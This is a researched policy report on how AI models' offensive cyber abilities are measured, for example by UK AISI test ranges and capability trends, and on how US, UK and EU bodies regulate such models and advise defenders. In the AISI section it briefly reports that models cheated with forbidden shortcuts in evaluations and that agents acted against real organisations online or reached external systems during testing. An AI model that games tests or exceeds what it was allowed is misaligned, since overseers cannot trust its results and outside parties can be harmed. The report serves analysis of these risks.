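# How governments frame AI offensive cyber capability and the needs of defenders

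## What can AI do for attackers and defenders, and what have governments measured?

An AI model has offensive cyber capability if it can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or carry out the steps of an attack on a computer network. The general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell have this capability largely because they are good at programming. Both attackers and defenders can use it. For example, a criminal can use a model to break into a hospital's network, while the hospital's IT staff can use one to find and fix the flaws first.

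Governments have been testing for this ability since 2023. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs that country's tests and often gets access to models before their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has published less of this work. Both governments have also had to consider who should have access to the strongest models. That dispute escalated in June 2026, when the US government issued an order against two of Anthropic's models.

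### One request, two people

Suppose a hospital runs an online booking system for patients. Because of a programming mistake in the login page, a certain input lets a visitor in without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens the system's security. A script that sends that input and retrieves the patient list is an exploit. When the software's maker learns of the mistake, it publishes a patch, a corrected version of the code. The script stops working once the hospital installs the patch. Until then, the patch may increase the hospital's risk, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the mistake was.

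Suppose somebody pastes the hospital's login code into an AI model and asks for a working exploit. The person could be a penetration tester, a specialist whom the hospital pays to attack its systems before criminals do. The hospital has a long list of possible flaws, and she needs to find out which of them would really let a stranger in. The person could also be a criminal who plans to sell the patient list. Their requests may be identical, and so may the code they get back. They differ in whether they have the hospital's permission and in what they do next, neither of which appears in the text.

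How much the model adds also differs between users. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over what they could do without it. If the tester could have written the script herself in an afternoon, the model saves her an afternoon, while a criminal who can't program gets a script he could not have written. But the defender can just as easily gain more, as when a model adds little to what a well-funded gang can do and a great deal to what a hospital with two IT staff can do. Most of the scores below show what a model does by itself, so they are only indirect evidence of uplift.

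Developers use safeguards such as refusals, filters and account checks to try to stop people from using their models for harm. Security testers and criminals both request exploits, so companies have started to vary access by user instead of refusing or answering every request. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra will not build proof-of-concept exploits, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI planned to offer its fuller cyber abilities later through Daybreak, a programme for users who earn its trust. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, reports that testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried. For some kinds of harmful request, though, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

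In November 2026 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using agent software designed for authorised attack exercises, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC added that these tools exploit no new kinds of weakness and give a typical attacker no new capability. On that account, AI has so far helped attackers only with speed, scale and cost.

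### How AISI tests a model

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The puzzles cover vulnerability research, attacks on websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts them into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the tiers as technical non-expert (such as a data analyst), apprentice (roughly one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (ten years or more). The paper put the best freely downloadable models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

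In early 2024, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time. By late 2025, their success rate had risen to 50%. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks of each other in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises AISI's test of GPT-5.5 on a suite of 95 tasks. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the slightly older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

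The order of the top two models deserves little weight. Less than three points separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, while Mythos Preview's own score differs by more than four points between two AISI publications. It had scored 73% on expert tasks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published a few weeks earlier. The gap between these two models and GPT-5.4, 16 points or more, is more reliable.

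Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from a first foothold to the end. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

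A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates a site with industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so AISI learned little about attacks on industrial machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model, a version saved further along in its development, solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's capability rose without a new product, which matters for anyone who hopes to regulate by model name.

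The US government has published less testing. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of a Chinese model. The test included ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model is given a known vulnerability and must produce a complete working exploit, which is close to what the tester and the criminal above requested. The two institutes found Kimi K3 behind the leading closed US models.

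### Time horizons, and the arithmetic of doubling

Pass rates stop being informative once models pass nearly every task in a suite. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning it should succeed four times in five on tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may be much faster or slower than the expert.

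To get the figure, AISI assigns every task a human completion time, measured with experts for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It uses the drop in each model's success rate as tasks get longer to find the task length at which the model still succeeds 80% of the time. Then it fits an exponential curve to these lengths for the best models of each period. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

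The November estimate, a doubling time of 8 months, means growth of about 2.8-fold a year (2^(12/8)), while the February estimate of 4.7 months means about 5.9-fold (2^(12/4.7)). At those rates, a 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes or to over an hour and a half. After two years, it would be 8 times or roughly 34 times as long. An agency that planned its defences around the November estimate would have badly underestimated the growth if the February one held.

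Outside estimates are similar to AISI's. METR, a research non-profit, has published results on general software tasks that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

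Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend, but AISI's suite has too few long tasks to measure by how much. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, few of them have human timings, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI imposes to keep old and new models comparable but acknowledges understates what they can do. Without the cap, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated.

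### Zero Energy

AISI responded with a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the model to discover, and it follows many of the practices that security professionals recommend.

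Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government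 had not expected anyone to solve the range until 2027.

A publicly known model can now take over a reasonably well-kept simulated network by itself, for less than the price of a day's human consultancy. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are evidence of capability but little evidence of what a member of the public could get the released versions to do. How far the results carry over to real networks is also less clear. Like its predecessors, Zero Energy has no active defenders to watch the alerts or throw the intruder out. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists other gaps that AISI acknowledges: no cloud systems, no real users, a network smaller than most companies have, and a configuration error that gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended.

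The missing defenders matter most because an attacker on a monitored network would need to avoid detection, and a separate evaluation suggests that this skill has barely improved. The testing firm Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra through its own challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that scores rose from 85% to 100% between the two models in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, the skill of staying undetected. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI calls its own findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the novel behaviour probably points to abilities its range did not draw out. AISI and Irregular could both be right, because AISI's claim concerns the skills its range tested, which did not include evasion.

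AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated, by taking shortcuts the test forbids, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Later that month, AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations over the open internet in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm.

### The same ability, pointed at the government's own code

The best-documented defensive trial is also British. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the NCSC and the UK's science and technology ministry run jointly, held weekly hackathons. Staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code for vulnerabilities. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for the month at a cost of £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 a finding, excluding labour.

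One of the critical flaws the models found was in a repository behind a key digital service. An outsider could post a specially structured comment on a proposed code change, and an automated process would run part of the comment as a program. The outsider might then have stolen the credentials the process used and altered the code. The usual protection against unknown contributors did not apply because it covered only the code change, not the comment. Models also traced flaws across the boundaries between services, which GC3 says traditional scanners cannot do.

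But the £32 buys only a finding, which is a claim that something may be wrong. Some of the 407 findings were already known, and other controls made them harmless. Agents produced candidates far faster than people could check them, and poorly aimed runs wasted tokens on unimportant code and left already stretched security teams to sort the results. The teams that did well made sorting part of their process. One used six AI stages in sequence, each challenging the previous stage's output, and then had a person check every line. Another ran conventional scanners first and gave the model their output as leads.

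Repair was slower still. As GC3 put it, "Finding isn't the same as fixing", and each confirmed flaw still had to be prioritised, patched and reviewed in the usual way. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Software makers face the same work on a larger scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Organisations that use the software, such as hospitals, must then install each patch before it protects them.

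A comparison with Zero Energy shows that defenders have more work to do than attackers, which token prices don't reflect. An attacker can stop after finding one working route, whereas the nine organisations had to deal with all 407 candidates. The code was public, so an outsider could have paid for much the same search. The defenders' advantage was that they could fix what they found, but that depends more on staff time than on the model. GC3 concluded that many models at or near the frontier perform comparably at scanning code when people set the task up well. In Zero Energy, by contrast, one generation of model failed every run and the next failed none. The difference suggests that defenders may need the very strongest model more for rehearsing a whole attack than for reading code.

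The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the AI added. No other teams searched the same repositories for a month with only conventional scanners, or with penetration testers and no model. Teams would surely have found some of the 407 without AI, particularly where they began with scanner output, and nine organisations bringing specialists together every week would probably have found something with any tools. GC3 plans a second phase with more departments, additional models and closed-source systems, where outsiders cannot download the code and run the same search.

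## How do governments define a dangerous cyber model, and what do they ask of its developer?

To act on test results like these, a government has to decide which models are dangerous enough to concern it and what it can ask of their developers. US presidents have issued two executive orders on these questions. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report to the Commerce Department. Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. His own order, signed in June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine their models early. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only by using a power that the president already has under the Constitution or an act of Congress.

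### Executive Order 14110 (2023)

Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a category called the dual-use foundation model. Under section 3(k), a model belongs to this category if it is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), has a wide range of uses, and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target. The other examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control by deception.

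A model counts if somebody could easily modify it to do these things. Safeguards don't exempt it, so a model that could attack a wide range of targets counts even if it refuses every such request. This was sensible, given that AISI later found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to impose the developer's duties in section 4.2. Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it. NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers,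 including finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. The section did not require companies to run tests or let Commerce block a release.

Commerce also had to define which models were subject to reporting. Until it did, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in a million seconds (10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6), or about eleven and a half days. A real training run would take longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, but the two thresholds were clearly designed together.

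Biden used the same numbers to look for foreign attackers. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. He relied on a different law for this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Section 4.3(b) of the order also gave the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days to complete pilots that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software and networks. Defense was responsible for national security systems and Homeland Security for the rest. Within 270 days of the order, each department had to report which vulnerabilities it had found and fixed and what it had learned. The British hackathons described above were much the same exercise, held two years later with far better models.

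In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed all their 270-day tasks, which would include the pilot reports, on schedule. But those reports went to the president's national security adviser, and Biden had not ordered anyone to publish them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal systems and ran the civilian pilot, said publicly that summer that AI worked best as a supplement to existing detection tools rather than a replacement.

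The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

### Executive Order 14409 (2026)

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to the announcement in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model posed serious cyber risks. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, a category based on those capabilities rather than on size. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies,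 after consulting CISA's director and several White House officials.

In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days count back from the partners' access, which comes before the general release, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before launch. The order doesn't set the time between the two releases.

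The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they don't apply to a model that the developer keeps for its own use. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien point out that companies use their strongest models internally first, sometimes long before release, and urge the NSA to test those too. Their colleague Theo Bearman criticises the lack of any role for outside evaluators and doubts that government testers can keep up alone.

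Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none. Biden had cited a statute for the reporting duty he imposed.

The defensive half of Trump's order is longer than that of Biden's. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for federal bodies, states, local governments and the companies that run essential services to get security tools. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities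 and the distribution of patches. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

None of this entitles a rural hospital to anything, and the order comes with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Jam Kraprayoon, another researcher at the institute, doubts that access alone would help much, because hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams and would need tools built around their own work. The British hackathons support his view, since checking and repair were the slow part.

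Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum on the government's own use of AI, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to the Congressional Research Service, it instructs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that the most advanced models are "broadly available to national security professionals", and to make sure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also instructs the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology, for instance through joint testing. The government is also a large customer for the models it examines. The Pentagon had already signed agreements with eight AI companies in May to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic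 Directive on AI* (2026).

### What changed between the two orders

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, until Commerce set other conditions | Cyber capability above a tested threshold |
| Dangers covered | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and others | Cyber |
| Developer's duty | Mandatory reports, including test results | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
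| Secrecy | Public definition and interim threshold | Classified tests and threshold |
| Lead agency | Commerce, with NIST writing test guidance | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding coverage |
| Help for defenders | Pilots on government systems | Wider access to tools, and a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities |

Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump's order partly "a rehash of proposals" from Biden's in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026). That is a fair description of the defensive provisions, but less so of the rest of the order, which drops the duty to report and uses a different kind of trigger.

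Compute is useful as a trigger because a company can calculate it before training starts, without running any tests. But it is only a proxy for ability, which is what Biden's own definition was about. A huge model may be mediocre at hacking, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold lets more dangerous models through each year. Tests measure that ability directly. For example, a cyber test showed that a later version of Mythos Preview could solve a simulated network that the earlier version had failed to solve, whereas a compute threshold would most likely have put both versions in the same class.

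A threshold based on testing is only as reliable as the tests. AISI's main suite became too easy within months, and the NSA's could also become too easy without anyone outside the agency knowing. Trump's trigger also doesn't cover models that are dangerous in other ways. Bearman argues that the threshold should account for biological and other weapons, and for a model's ability to speed up AI research.

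In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was still the government's main point of contact for AI companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A month later, Trump's order moved the job of judging models to the NSA and gave NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. The argument for choosing the NSA is that it knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian body. Objections are that it works in secret and that it has its own use for the models it judges, because it also breaks into foreign systems.

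Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice is disputed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues bluntly that the order set up involuntary licensing. As proof, it reports that by late June the administration had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Neither restriction can have been an application of the framework, which agencies did not finish until August, and the government used a separate export control directive against Anthropic. The episode does support the weaker claim that a company deciding whether to volunteer knows the government has other ways to stop it.

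The opposite worry is that a voluntary scheme will catch too little. The Congressional Research Service says that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, and reviewed it with companies the next day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft and sent in edits, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would get the details, and that nothing in the order required publication. The tests and the threshold are classified but the framework is not, so the White House chose to withhold it. A White House official told The Next Web that if things are unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are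 going to broadcast them to everyone".

Everything known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limits on their own employees' access. If that is right, the review would at least briefly restrict the internal use that O'Brien worries about.

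Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. This is an odd gap for a policy about attackers, because the best open models were only months behind the leading closed models in AISI's tests. Early review would also matter most for open models, because a developer can't withdraw one after release. But the strongest come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit them to the NSA voluntarily. Some American developers of open models object that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

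The critics come from different political camps. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, one more arbitrary than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency in charge and has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would do that. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, five Democratic senators asked in August for the public standards and legal authorities behind any restriction on a model.

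On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump asking him to release the White House AI framework. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose two lead signers include Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions, but calls for the standards, requirements and structure to be public. The signers argue that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress can't sensibly legislate on AI testing without knowing what the executive branch already does.

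This side of the argument seems stronger. There is a decent case for classifying the benchmark, because publishing it would help developers train for it and might show attackers which skills the government fears most. Those reasons don't apply to who reviews a model, how partners are chosen or what happens when a company disagrees, and the White House official's answer gave no reason for withholding those details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) set out what remained unclear, including whether developers in the scheme may share their models with foreign governments.

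Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, describes a 13 October letter from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. They want the Commerce centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to lead work on measurable security standards, including standards for the places where companies test models. They also want the centre, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to become federal test sites for cyber and other dangers, with testing open to universities and qualified private firms. The letter also calls for more aggressive use of AI for defence. It isn't binding, but its proposals would return much of the work to civilian agencies.

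### The White House Accord

By then the administration had made a separate bargain with the largest developers. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

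- controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The executive orders are mostly about what people might do with a model. The accord also asks companies to ensure that models don't hack into systems on their own in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached external systems during testing.

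Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. In December, the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

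The auditors are due a month before the standards, so companies will hire them before settling the standards for the audit. The auditors' independence is also uncertain. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated, at OpenAI's invitation, a breach by OpenAI's agents. Johnson reports that non-disclosure agreements restrict what such researchers can discuss. An auditor under similar terms could tell a company that its cyber controls are failing without the government or any defender finding out.

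### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has gone further towards binding rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce, and gives automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing as examples. Signing is optional, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, and its original timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. The UK has relied on companies agreeing to let AISI test their models. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to impose legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had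 introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Neither the EU nor the UK has made clear whether it could be a trusted partner under the American framework. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply.

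## What do cyber security agencies say defenders need?

Trump's June order was about which models are dangerous and who should see them first. The agencies that advise defenders have instead mostly told organisations to fix weaknesses they already know about, by patching sooner, taking machines off the internet and requiring stronger logins. They write less about the staff and money this takes, and very little about which defenders should have the strongest models.

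### Known techniques, used faster

In its May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC said attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study targets, find flaws, write exploits and sort through stolen data. It expected this to make intrusions more frequent and more damaging, but through existing techniques rather than new ones. It thought AI would most change how attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. They were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten that time further.

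The NCSC forecast only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, which means about 5% or less on the British intelligence community's probability scale. It therefore predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that don't. It did not propose a way to close the gap.

The prediction about techniques has held up well. Martin reported that in November 2026 the NCSC said best practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. There is at least one possible exception. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used an AI attack tool called Cairn to find what may have been a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch yet (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

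The NCSC's forecast on automation was less successful, and probably too cautious. It thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and in July 2026 it had still not seen one carried out from start to finish on real systems. But by late November, Italy's cyber agency had described attacks by teams of six AI agents, one of which gave the others tasks and checked their work. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that these teams compromised large numbers of systems within hours without human help, and sometimes wrote new malicious code to get past security tools. It is debatable whether these attacks count as "advanced".

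The NCSC has since published an assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The agency expects attackers by then to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. It also considers AI-powered malware "highly likely" to be used in a ransomware attack on that infrastructure.

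### The warnings of June and December 2026

The Five Eyes are the intelligence allies Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. On 22 June 2026, officials from six of their cyber agencies, including the NCSC, the NSA and CISA, warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They addressed company boards and executives and asked for five practical actions:

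- cut unnecessary access and connections to the outside
- speed up patching
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- tighten control over who can log in to what
- prepare for incidents, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed

The officials acknowledged that none of this was new, only more urgent.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which CISA released on 1 December, is about software that lets a language model run hacking tools and carry out stages of an attack by itself. CISA had already responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure companies, but declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig reports that Canadian officials had handled cases in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to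 its cloud systems.

Like the NCSC, CISA says the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques attackers use. Much of its guide repeats the June advice in more technical detail. For example, CISA recommends logins that resist phishing, accounts with no more access than they need, and networks divided so that an intruder can't move freely.

Some of the advice is more specific to AI. CISA tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working. The NCSC also found that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that this may not last. Attackers are already trying to make their tools harder to detect. In its assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes an attacker who used several AI agents to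 test malware against different security products.

CISA also wants organisations to name in advance the people who can take agreed steps to contain an attack. If an intruder needs less than three hours, a defender who has to find a senior manager before disconnecting a server may be too late.

### Patching as an order and as advice

CISA can make some of this compulsory for civilian federal agencies through its binding operational directives. Hospitals, companies and state governments can treat the directives as advice. The December guide refers readers to one of them, BOD 26-04, for help deciding which security updates to install first.

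A week after Trump's order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* that CISA would direct agencies to guard first against the most devastating attacks. Trump had given CISA 30 days to issue directives, so BOD 26-04 may well have been part of its response, but the timing doesn't prove it.

Ranking patches matters because AI produces more of them than most organisations can install at once. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's separate NCSC, suggests that leaders ask whether their process for handling vulnerabilities needs to change.

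British advice has since become more urgent. After two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' summary, the NCSC tells IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. A bank with a night shift might be able to patch that quickly, but a small hospital that has to test each update before installing it on clinical systems probably couldn't without more staff.

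### Staff and money

The agencies say less about where those people would come from. In a single line, the Five Eyes officials ask boards to give their security leaders "authority and resources". CISA doesn't ask for more staff or money in its December guide. Most of the items on its list require staff time, though an alert for technicians is perhaps the wrong place to ask for those.

According to Martin, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap", and criticised organisations for delaying upgrades to save money. The British government planned to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Liability would put some of the cost on the companies that write the flawed software, whereas most of the advice leaves it with the customer.

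Other British measures ask for commitments instead of providing funds. A voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge began in July with 60 signatories, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). The signatories promise to make security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free warning service and require Cyber Essentials, a basic security standard, across their supply chains. The government had already asked for much the same in an open letter to business leaders. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the letter recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional attacks.

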